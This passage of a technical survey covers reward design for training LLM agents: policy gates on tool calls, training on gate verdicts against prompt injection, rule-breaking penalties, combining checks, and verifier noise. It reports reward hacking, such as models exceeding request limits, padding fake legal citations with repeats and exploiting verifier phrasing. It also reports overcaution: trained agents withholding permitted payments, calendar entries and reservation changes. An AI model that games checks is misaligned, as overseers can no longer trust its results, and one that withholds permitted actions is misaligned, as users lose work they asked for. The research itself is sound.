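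Rules extracted this way describe what people preferred, which may differ from what a developer's policy says. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. A method that learns rules from preferences could learn to favour such responses too.

### From policy text to a gate

For rules about actions, the verifier can block tool calls. Each rule in Yu and colleagues' system names one or more tools and a condition. A "forbidden" rule blocks the tools while the condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until it is true. The shop could forbid the refund tool when a purchase is more than 30 days old, or it could make a purchase date within the last 30 days a precondition. If the purchase date is missing, the forbidden rule allows the refund but the precondition rule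 blocks it, so the system uses preconditions by default for rules about confirmation and authorization.

The gate uses only facts from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't issue a refund by claiming that the customer has confirmed it.

Writing such rules by hand takes time, so the system has a language model propose them. A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions that a program can test. The language model then reads each clause of the policy five times and matches it to conditions and tools. A program discards or repairs rules that can't work, and a majority vote removes proposals that appear too rarely.

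The repairs matter because many of the proposed rules would have broken the agent. For example, the retail policy says that an agent must authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The program found similar faults in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate test without these safeguards, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

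A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which an agent should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them.

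With the repaired gates, the share of executed airline changes on τ²-bench that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and task completion barely changed. These figures cover only the clauses in the hand-written rules used for scoring. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. If a developer uses such a gate as a reward, the model gets no signal about the parts of the policy that the gate doesn't cover.

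### Training on the gate's verdicts

A gate can block a forbidden call, but it doesn't change the model, which may make the same call in the next conversation. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses the gate's verdicts to train the model as well.

The experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel and office tasks. Some of the documents and messages the agents read contain instructions planted by an attacker, a problem known as prompt injection. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu used a one-page policy for each of the three areas and compiled the policies into gates with the system described above. One banking rule allows payments only to people the user named or people already in the account's history.

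Training then works as follows:

1. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempts each training task several times, with and without planted instructions. This produced 2,351 rollouts.
2. The gate replays each rollout and counts the calls it would have denied. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the task.
3. The model trains on up to eight rollouts per task that were successful and contained no forbidden call. There were 158 of these.
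4. A program builds preference pairs for DPO. The better rollout in each pair is a successful one without violations. The worse one contains a violation, and the program cuts it off just after the first forbidden call. There were 113 pairs.

The reward for a rollout is

r = u − λv

where u is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of forbidden calls, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ at 0.5, a clean success earns 1, a success with one forbidden call earns 0.5, and a failure with two forbidden calls earns −1. A rollout in which the agent does nothing and fails earns 0.

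Yu doesn't train on this number directly. Steps 3 and 4 use only the task result and whether v is zero, so the value of λ has no effect. The experiments therefore test the verdicts as a filter and as labels for preference pairs, but not the formula as an online reward.

To find out what the gate contributes, Yu trained several versions of the model that differed in how the program chose the worse rollouts. The table shows their results on tasks kept out of training, with planted instructions present and the gate switched off.

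| Training | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Filter: all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Filter: successes without violations | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Pairs: failures without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Pairs: any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Pairs: runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
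| Pairs: runs with a forbidden call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Using the gate as a filter added little, because only 71 of the 570 successful training rollouts contained a violation and removing them hardly changed what the model imitated. The preference pairs made much more difference because they also used the failed rollouts, which contained most of the violations.

The most informative comparison used only violation-free failures as the worse side of each preference pair. The better side had the same kind of successful rollouts as the gate's pairs, but the rate of forbidden calls stayed at 31.9%. Randomly chosen failures, 55% of which contained a violation, gave a rate between those of the other two versions. The violation-free version had fewer pairs, but this doesn't explain its higher rate, since cutting the gate's pairs to the same number gave a rate of 6.2% in one run.

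The gate also shows where a rollout went wrong. When the program cut the worse rollouts at a random point instead of at the forbidden call, the rate rose from 9.2% to 16.9% in a single training run. This suggests that knowing the location helps, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be close to zero.

The advantage over attack labels is less clear than it appears in the table. The same gate chose the training examples and counted the forbidden calls in the test, so a model trained on its output should do well on that count. The benchmark measures successful attacks independently of the gate, and on that measure the two versions did equally well. Yu argues that the model learns more from the gate because it marks every forbidden call, even when the attack fails. That is plausible, and it matters to a developer who wants the model to follow the policy in general.

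Some of what the model learned carried over to new conditions. With a differently worded attack, forbidden calls fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. Training only on banking and travel tasks reduced the share of office tasks with forbidden calls from 34.8% to 16.7%, compared with 14.1% when training included office tasks. But most of this improvement involved the tools for sending emails and creating calendar events, which the travel tasks also use. Forbidden file deletions, which are possible only in the office tasks, rose from 3.9% to 8.3% of runs.

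### What did the model stop doing?

A model can avoid forbidden calls by learning which calls the policy permits or by using the tool less. Yu's model did some of both.

The average number of completed tasks rose slightly, but the completion rate for travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. Two of the six travel tasks in the test required the agent to create a calendar entry. Across 14 runs of these two tasks, the untrained model succeeded in nine, while the trained model succeeded in none because it had stopped creating calendar entries on travel tasks.

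It also nearly stopped making payments on banking tasks, where permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Not all of the permitted payments were useful, because the gate allows payments that an attacker has induced if the recipient is already in the account's history. The share of banking tasks completed stayed at 40%, so the practical loss is harder to judge than in travel.

In a separate test, Yu gave the model 41 situations in which it could use a tool in either a permitted or a forbidden way. Before training, it made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them and the permitted call in 19.5%. After training, it made the forbidden call in 0% and the permitted call in 24.4%. The model distinguished permitted from forbidden payments and emails to some extent, but it withheld every hotel reservation and calendar entry, including the permitted ones. Thirteen of the 41 situations also appeared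 in the training examples, which may have made the test easier.

According to Yu, the model needs to see a tool used both properly and improperly. If nearly every example of a tool ends in a violation, the model most easily learns to avoid the tool. The safe rollouts contained no legitimate uses of the payment tool. This explanation fits calendar entries less well, because there were 25 legitimate uses in travel and the model still stopped making them. Limiting the number of bad examples for each tool raised overall task completion to 43.9%, but left travel at 16.7%.

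The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's forbidden calls fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, about as much as the larger model's, but its task completion fell more, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

The worst case was the airline domain of τ²-bench. After training on preference pairs, the model made no changes to any reservation in 60 simulated conversations, so it had no violations. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, because in some of them the correct outcome is to leave the reservation as it is. Before this stage, when it had already been trained on filtered examples, it completed 40.0%. The untrained model completed 21.7%, so someone who compared it with the preference-trained model only on violations and task completion might conclude that training had worked.

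Yu attributes the collapse to how τ²-bench scores tasks. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change usually makes the task fail. At least 95% of the successful rollouts were already free of violations, so the gate could add little. The bad examples were mostly the kinds of changes that the tasks required, and the model could lower their probability by making no changes at all.

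These results are a good reason to report both how often a trained agent acts and how often it breaks the rules. They also support Yu's advice to keep the gate running after training. With the gate on, the trained model completed 36.0% of the AgentDojo tasks and the untrained model 32.2%, and no attack succeeded against either. The gate intervened in 8.8% of the trained model's runs, compared with 39.2% of the untrained model's.

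### Checking the gate first

Mistakes in the gates cause some of the lost actions. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's rollouts through the gate before training, to look for cases where the gate refuses an action that the user asked for and the task needs.

On AgentDojo, this check found five tasks in which the gates blocked legitimate actions. In one, the user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar. The gate detects requests by searching for twelve words or phrases, such as "update", "schedule" or "send", and "add" isn't among them. In another, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The account number appeared only in the bill, so the gate treated the recipient as unknown. The other three involved calendar events and a shared file whose details the user hadn't specified.

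Yu trained on these gates without correcting them. In 26 of the 71 successful rollouts that contained a violation, the gate had refused the action the user requested. The filter removed them all from the good examples. The model therefore saw no legitimate payments, because the only successful payments in the training data were of that bill.

The check takes little extra compute because the rollouts already exist and the gate is an ordinary program. It can find a false reject only if the untrained model attempts the action, so it may miss actions that the model rarely manages. It also doesn't find false accepts, such as when an attacker induces a payment to a recipient in the account's history. Finding those requires a separate review of what the gate allows.

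Two related projects also reward agents for following procedures. AgentLTL checks the order of an agent's actions against formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "authentication comes before any refund". RLVP rewards the outcome of a task and subtracts penalties for bad steps. According to Yu, AgentLTL takes the constraints in its benchmark from model solutions and RLVP uses hand-written penalties, so neither has to translate a policy document. Neither project covers planted instructions.

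### A penalty in online training

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tests a penalty as an online reward, using GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B. In one type of task, the model must complete a set of computing jobs and may make only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but nothing prevents the model from exceeding it, and extra requests let it complete more work. Before a task is used, a program confirms that the model can finish it within the limit and that breaking the limit would earn a higher task score.

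The reward is the task score, minus 1 if the model broke a rule at any point. Correcting the violation later doesn't remove the penalty. Unlike Yu's formula, this one doesn't count violations, so a model that has already broken a rule gets no further penalty for breaking it again.

The penalty for cheating must be larger than the reward gained by it. If the best honest run scores 0.7 and the best dishonest run scores 1.0 before the penalty, the penalty must exceed 0.3. With a smaller penalty, the dishonest run would still score higher, even though the verifier catches every violation.

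Shen compared the original model with one trained only on the task score and one trained with the penalty. Each model made 48 attempts under a strict limit and 48 under a looser one. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking any rule.

| | Original model | Task score only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
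| Work done, looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Lawful use of the extra allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the strict limit, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations. Training on the task score alone made the model more productive but much less compliant. Training with the penalty made the model more compliant than the original without reducing the work it did.

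The results under the looser limit show that the model hadn't simply learned to make fewer requests. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 requests under the strict limit and 17 under the looser one, and stayed within the rules both times. Yu's model, by contrast, disclosed calendar entries whether or not the policy allowed it.

One likely reason for the difference is that every one of Shen's tasks had an honest solution, and the model was rewarded for finding it. Shen's model also kept producing new rollouts during training, so it could discover ways to do more work within the limit. Yu's model learned from a fixed set of examples, and for some tools nearly all of them were bad. Checking compliance was also easier in Shen's experiment because the system that generated each task also defined its rules, so there was no policy document to misinterpret. The two experiments differ in too many ways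 to say which of these factors mattered most.

The penalty's effect carried over to some new situations. When Shen changed the size of the limit and the wording of the rule, the model trained with the penalty committed a profitable violation in 1 of 288 attempts. The original model did so in 10, and the model trained only on the task score in 135. In another test, the models had to publish a piece of work with up-to-date evidence and approval while the requirements changed. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of these tasks safely, compared with 67.2% for the original. When permission to use an outside vendor could also change, the figures fell to 56.3% and 42.2%.

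Shen also found that a model can learn to break rules even when most of its training tasks don't reward violations. In one run without the penalty, only a quarter of the tasks rewarded them. After 128 updates, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts at the computing tasks under the strict limit.

Adding the penalty after the model had already learned to exceed the limit helped only partly. Further training on the task score left violations in 44 of 48 attempts, and further training with the penalty left them in 34. A developer who plans to use a policy check as a reward should therefore have it ready before training on the task begins.

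## How should several checks be combined into one reward?

GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout, but the headphones reply gets three verdicts. Let c, s and p be 1 when a reply passes the citation, schema and policy checks, and 0 when it fails them. The method of combining these numbers matters most for replies that pass some checks and fail others, such as these:

- **Response A** is well cited and follows the policy, but its JSON is broken (c = 1, s = 0, p = 1).
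- **Response B** is a bare refusal in valid JSON. It cites nothing and breaks no rule (c = 0, s = 1, p = 1).
- **Response F** is well cited and in valid JSON, but it orders an action that the policy forbids (c = 1, s = 1, p = 0).

### Sums, products and preconditions

The table shows the reward for each of the three responses under six schemes. In a scheme with a precondition, a response gets the weighted sum if it passes the named check and 0 if it fails. A perfect response gets 1 under every scheme.

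| Scheme | A: broken JSON | B: bare refusal | F: forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5c + 0.2s + 0.3p | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Product, c × s × p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schema as a precondition | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Policy as a precondition | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Citation as a precondition | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Citation and policy as preconditions | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, A beats B. If schema validity becomes a precondition, A drops to 0 while B keeps its 0.5, so training now reinforces B, the refusal. In a group containing only these two replies, the advantages of +1 and −1 swap. Adding a perfect reply to the group would make the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the refusal's advantage would be zero. The risk of reinforcing refusals is therefore greatest early in training, when perfect replies are rare.

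The shop's software can't read A, which a developer could cite to defend the precondition. That is a good reason to send the customer B. But A is the better reply for the model to learn from, since it may need only a closing brace, while B lacks everything the customer asked for.

A developer could enforce valid JSON less harshly. Constrained decoding would prevent A's error. The developer could also reduce the reward for a schema error instead of removing it, as Feng and colleagues did with their multiplier of 0.8. A would then score 0.64, which is still more than B. Any multiplier above 0.625 keeps A ahead.

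With the weighted sum, however, good marks on two checks can offset a failure on the third. F outranks B, so training would favour a forbidden action over a refusal. Making policy compliance a precondition for reward fixes this.

Multiplying the check scores gives 0 to any reply that fails a check, however well it does on the others. All three imperfect replies therefore score 0, and a group without a perfect reply provides no training signal. Suppose that 50% of replies pass the citation check, 60% the schema check and 80% the policy check, independently of each other. Only 24% would pass all three, and about a third of groups of four would contain no perfect reply.

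The last row of the table gives the most sensible ranking for the headphones request, but it gives a refusal and a forbidden action the same score. A developer who considers the forbidden action worse can subtract a penalty for it, as Shen did. The ranking also assumes that the shop's pages contain an answer. If they don't, a response that says so needs its own reward.

### What does the total hide?

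Even with sensible weights, GRPO loses some information when it adds up the rewards and normalises only the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *GDPO* with two rollouts and two equally weighted checks. If one rollout fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 both times (calculating the standard deviation with G − 1), so a rollout gets the same advantage for passing both checks as for passing one.

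Their method, GDPO, normalises each check separately before adding:

A_i = Σ_k w_k × (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

Here r_k,i is rollout i's reward from check k, w_k is the weight of that check, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. GDPO then normalises the results across the whole batch, which stops the advantages from growing as developers add checks. Before this step, the better rollout in the example gets +0.71 for passing one check and +1.41 for passing both.

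Rollouts that pass different checks can also get the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum, if the rest of the group is the same. This isn't necessarily a fault. If a developer weights citations and JSON equally, a reply that passes only the citation check is, by the developer's own standard, as good as one that passes only the JSON check.

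GDPO doesn't always separate replies with equal totals either. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts, two of which pass only the first check and one only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no signal. GDPO normalises each check separately, which gives 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first check and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights these cancel exactly, so GDPO provides no signal either, although Liu and colleagues write that it would.

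Differences in scale are a better reason to normalise each reward separately. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that the reward with the largest range can dominate a shared standard deviation. Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment had this problem, because the reward for correct tool calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct format was 0 or 1. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

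| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GRPO without division by the standard deviation can produce more distinct advantages than ordinary GRPO, yet it never learned the format, so the number of distinct advantages can't fully explain GDPO's success. The scale of the advantages probably matters too. Ordinary GRPO's division amplifies the format reward in groups where only the format varies, while GDPO amplifies it in every group where the format varies.

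GDPO also did better in an experiment with a small model on mathematics, where both rewards were 0 or 1, so scale doesn't fully explain its advantage either. On programming tasks with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but the programs from GDPO-trained models had fewer bugs.

A drawback of separate normalisation is that it penalises rare failures heavily. Suppose that 15 of 16 replies have valid JSON and half have good citations. The one reply with broken JSON gets −3.9 for that check, while a reply with a bad citation gets only −1. With equal weights, broken JSON therefore counts almost four times as much as a bad citation.

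This may help explain why four attempts to use separate normalisation failed in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs. It attributes the first failure to dilution across five rewards and recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness instead. These logs are weak evidence against GDPO, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five rewards. Good scores on the other four could then outweigh a violation, as they do for response F under the weighted sum.

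### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight of easy checks is a poor way to make a model concentrate on a hard one. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward had little effect on how many responses ran too long, and only cutting it to a quarter made a clear difference.

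The length reward then went only to correct answers. If the correctness and length rewards are simply added, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn 1. With the correctness condition, the short wrong answer earns 0, the long correct one earns 1, and a short correct one earns 2.

On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, this raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The model scored 55.4% before training, so only GDPO with the condition improved on that score. But more responses exceeded the limit: 29.2% instead of 2.1% with GRPO, and 12.3% instead of 0.2% with GDPO. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the exam has only 30 questions and accuracy on an easier set of problems didn't improve.

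In the headphones example, this approach would reward valid JSON and policy compliance only when the citation is good (the "citation as a precondition" row of the table). It ranks the bare refusal last, as intended. But it is risky for the policy check, because a reply with a bad citation would get the same reward whether or not it also broke a rule. A policy penalty that applies regardless of the citation avoids this problem.

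He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, use a condition to discourage lucky guesses. Their model checks a claim by searching a collection of texts up to three times. It then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the passages it relied on. The reward is

R = L × w + E + F

- L is 2 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.
- E is the number of passages that appear in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either.
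- F is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise.
- w, the validity weight, is 1 if the model found every reference passage, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 if it found half or fewer.

Suppose a claim has three reference passages and the model finds one, lists nothing else and guesses the right label. It would earn 2 + 0.33 + 1 = 3.33 out of 4 without the validity weight, but earns 1.33 with it. Zhang and colleagues used the opposite condition, giving their search agents credit for evidence only when the answer was correct.

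Joint accuracy requires both the right label and the right evidence. With the full reward, Qwen2.5-3B's joint accuracy rose from 16.9% to 28.9% on one of the two training datasets and from 19.0% to 49.1% on FEVER, which was not used for training. When He and colleagues removed the validity weight, accuracy was lower throughout training, and the share of Qwen's responses that covered all the reference passages fell sharply after about 60 steps before partly recovering. They interpret the drop as the model finding a shortcut. The comparisons with and without the validity weight use training curves, so they don't show how much the weight helps on new claims.

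As a side effect, the validity weight penalises a model for proving a claim with passages that are not in the reference list. He et al. reduced this risk by keeping only the examples on which GPT-4o reproduced the reference label and passages exactly, about 70% of the total.

The weight also makes abstention more attractive, because it is always 1 for claims whose correct label is "not enough information". A correct "not enough information" earns 2 points, while a correct "supported" earns only 1 if the model has found two of three reference passages. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Qwen's label accuracy rose from 54.4% to 63.4%. A third of the claims lacked enough information, and Qwen's accuracy on these rose from 63.7% to 90.3%, which is enough to account for almost all of the overall gain. The Llama model's gains seem to be spread more evenly across the labels.

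### Stages and schedules

A developer can train on the checks in stages rather than combining them all at once, as Ground-GRPO did by training on answerable questions and then mixed ones. But a stage that rewards only valid JSON would give the bare refusal full marks and A nothing, so the model might learn to refuse before the citation reward is added. Teaching the format through examples of good replies avoids this.

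The order in which a model will learn the checks is also hard to predict. Hu and Wu's recipe model improved at parsing before it improved at content. *SAW* (2026) reports the reverse in a tool-calling experiment, where the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. *SAW* therefore adjusts the reward weights during training.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, go further and switch rewards off entirely. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Chinese court cases and then applied reinforcement learning. The primary rewards, which measure performance on the legal tasks themselves, stay on throughout. Six auxiliary rewards cover the output tags, the JSON schema, the format of statute citations, the writing style, whether the cited statutes are real, and whether they support the conclusion. The schedule works as follows:

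1. Training starts with the primary rewards and one auxiliary reward.
2. At regular intervals, a program measures the model's performance on a separate set of cases.
3. If the best score has barely improved over the last four intervals, the program retires the auxiliary reward.
4. The program restores the best version of the model from that period, discarding any later updates, and switches on the next auxiliary reward.
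5. After the last auxiliary reward, training continues with the primary rewards alone.

The table shows the average scores on ChJGBench, a benchmark of real Chinese cases.

| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| All rewards summed | 0.7671 |
| Primary rewards only | 0.7684 |
| One auxiliary reward at a time, without restoring the best version | 0.7718 |
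| The full schedule | 0.7786 |

Summing all the rewards produced almost no improvement, and the full schedule did best. Hu and colleagues also ran the schedule with the auxiliary rewards in five different orders, starting from the model before fine-tuning. The scores ranged from 0.6671 to 0.6735, so differences of a few thousandths may be noise, and the small gap between the summed rewards and the primary rewards is hard to interpret.

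About two-thirds of the full schedule's lead over the primary rewards came from restoring the best version. The discarded updates don't count towards the training budget, so the full schedule may also have used more computation than the alternatives. A useful comparison would be an ordinary run that used the same amount of computation and also kept its best version.

The clearest case for retiring a reward comes from a separate experiment with the check for real statutes, which computes the share of citations that match a real law. When Hu and colleagues left this check on throughout training, its score rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right law barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model diluted its invented citations by repeating real ones, which raised the average number of citations per response from 3.2 to 12.5. For example, a response with two real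 citations and one fake scores 0.67, but citing each real statute three times raises the score to 6/7, or 0.86.

With the schedule, the average was 4.3 citations, and the score for applying the law reached 0.681. Counting each statute only once would be a simpler way to remove the reward for repetition.

A check that every rollout passes is saturated. Retiring it gains little, and if it stays on, it will penalise the model if the old errors return. Shao and colleagues had to switch their citation reward back on after citation performance dropped. It therefore makes sense to keep exact checks that need little compute, such as JSON validation, and to consider retiring mainly checks that need a lot of compute or that the model has begun to exploit.

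### Correcting for unreliable verdicts

The scores for A, B and F are right only if every verdict is correct. That is a reasonable assumption for a JSON parser but not for a citation judge, and errors give a check less influence than its stated weight. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of good citations. If it judged response A under the weighted sum, A would score 0.8 just over half the time and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of about 0.57. The refusal would always score 0.5 because it has no citation to misjudge, so A's average lead would shrink from 0.3 to less than 0.07.

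Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how to correct the average. Let T be the true verdict, V the verifier's verdict, a the false-accept rate and b the false-reject rate. A good output passes with probability 1 − b and a bad one with probability a, so the average verdict is

E[V | T] = a + (1 − a − b) × T

Solving for T gives the corrected reward:

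(V − a) / (1 − a − b)

The formula requires a + b to be less than 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A good output then receives an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1, and a bad one receives 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0, apart from rounding.

This correction weights checks by reliability, but it gives the less reliable check larger rewards and penalties to make up for the influence it loses through errors. It doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate, and the larger rewards and penalties add random variation to training. The corrected rewards become very large as a + b approaches 1.

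GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the correction. If two rollouts pass a single check and two fail, the corrected rewards are 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14. Normalisation turns them into +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same values that uncorrected rewards would give. Cai and colleagues therefore avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. GDPO would cancel the correction too, because it normalises each check separately.

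With a single check and constant error rates, the correction changes little even without this division. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant a, so the correction only makes the step larger, in the same average direction. The formula is more useful for combining checks with different error rates, because it restores the developer's intended balance between them.

Cai and colleagues nevertheless report that when they added errors to the verdicts at these rates, corrected training on mathematics problems beat uncorrected training and came close to training with perfect verdicts. Part of the gain may come from changing the normalisation or giving the reward more influence relative to the penalty for drift.

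The formula also requires estimates of a and b. Cai and colleagues estimate b during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. Suppose 150 answers pass and the second verifier overturns 5 rejections in a 10% sample. This suggests about 50 false rejects in total, so b is roughly 50/(150 + 50), or 25%. A variant of their method needs only b. With b estimated this way, it improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models, compared with training on the original rule-based checker.

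The derivation assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is good. Cai and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by making false rejects more common for some answer formats than for others. Training with the correction still reached an average accuracy of 31.2%, compared with 17.6% without it.

A phrase that fools the verifier is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer measures a false-accept rate of 10%, and the model then discovers a wording that gets bad answers accepted 60% of the time. A bad answer with this wording earns an average of 0.6 without the correction, but (0.6 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.71 with the correction still using the old rate, so the formula makes the exploit more rewarding.

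## How much verifier error can training tolerate?

The correction formula in the last section assumes that a verifier's mistakes are random, and it can backfire if the model learns to cause them. The difference between random mistakes and ones the model learns to cause also matters in a disagreement about how accurate a verifier has to be. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that a model learned to program almost as well when every verdict was reversed in a fifth of its groups of rollouts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that a verifier with few errors at the start of training can still drive a model's accuracy to nearly zero. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found random false rejects more harmful than random false accepts, which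 is surprising if false accepts are the errors that models exploit.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good. It is systematic if the probability also depends on something else about the output, such as its format or a particular word. A citation judge that fails one good citation in ten for no discernible reason makes random errors. If it fails every good citation of a PDF, its errors are systematic, and the model being trained can learn to stop citing PDFs.

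### Random errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. Without noise, the reward was the share of tests a program passed, with a small penalty for omitting the code block. For the noisy runs, they reversed some verdicts during training, then evaluated the model on 90 other exercises using correct verdicts.

In the main experiment, each reversal swapped passes and failures for a whole group. This could happen to the headphones request if the shop's records had the wrong purchase date. The policy check would then fail every reply that ordered the refund and pass every reply that offered store credit.

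Training with clean verdicts raised the model's score from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing the verdicts in up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, but the losses were much larger at 40% and above. The small losses are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe error rate, although other papers have cited their work for a 15% limit.

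Reversing a group's rewards also reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At a 20% verifier error rate, the average update still points in the right direction and is 60% of its usual size. At 50%, the average update is zero.

Separate errors on individual rollouts do more damage than errors that reverse a whole group, probably because they scramble the ranking within the group. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups left the final score at 0.883, against 0.884 without noise. Reversing individual rollouts lowered it to 0.863, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852, though these two figures come from only two runs each. An LLM judge that reads each reply on its own probably makes errors more like the individual ones.

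Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and varied the false-accept and false-reject rates separately between 0 and 50%. The noisiest runs ended with lower accuracy, although in theory such errors should only slow learning. A false-accept rate a and a false-reject rate b multiply the average signal by 1 − a − b, the denominator of the correction formula, and training on a weaker signal should eventually reach the same accuracy. More rollouts per question helped. With 64 rollouts and 30% errors of both kinds, the larger model beat the same model trained with perfect verdicts and only 4 rollouts.

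Their conclusion about false rejects looks weaker. It rests largely on a curve fitted to the results, which for the larger model is

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565a − 0.936a² + 0.577b − 1.052b² − 1.978ab + 0.034 × log₂(rollouts)

This curve peaks at 30% false accepts and no false rejects, which the paper takes as a sign that some false accepts help and that false rejects always hurt. But with no false accepts, the same curve peaks at 27% false rejects, about 8 points above a perfect verifier. It is hard to believe that either kind of error helps this much. Each setting had only one run, and a simple curve may fit badly near zero. The smaller model's curve also conflicts with the paper's reading, because a 50% rate of false accepts lowers its score by about 14 points, while the same rate of false rejects lowers it by about 10.

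Other experiments found that false accepts did more harm than false rejects. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times per setting. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean verdicts, 47.8 with 10% false rejects and 46.8 with 10% false accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a programming experiment that held 1 − a − b at 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

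The model's starting accuracy may explain some of the variation. As with the citation judges, false accepts matter most when few outputs are good. By the same logic, a model whose outputs are nearly all good should be affected most by false rejects. This would fit the smaller model's greater sensitivity to false accepts, but the explanation is only a guess because the results come from single runs.

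Tolerance also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76% on a mathematics benchmark after training with clean rewards and 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to what the models learned before reinforcement learning, because further pretraining on mathematics made Llama behave more like Qwen. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used Qwen, so the reported tolerances may be too high for other models.

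### Errors that a model can learn to cause

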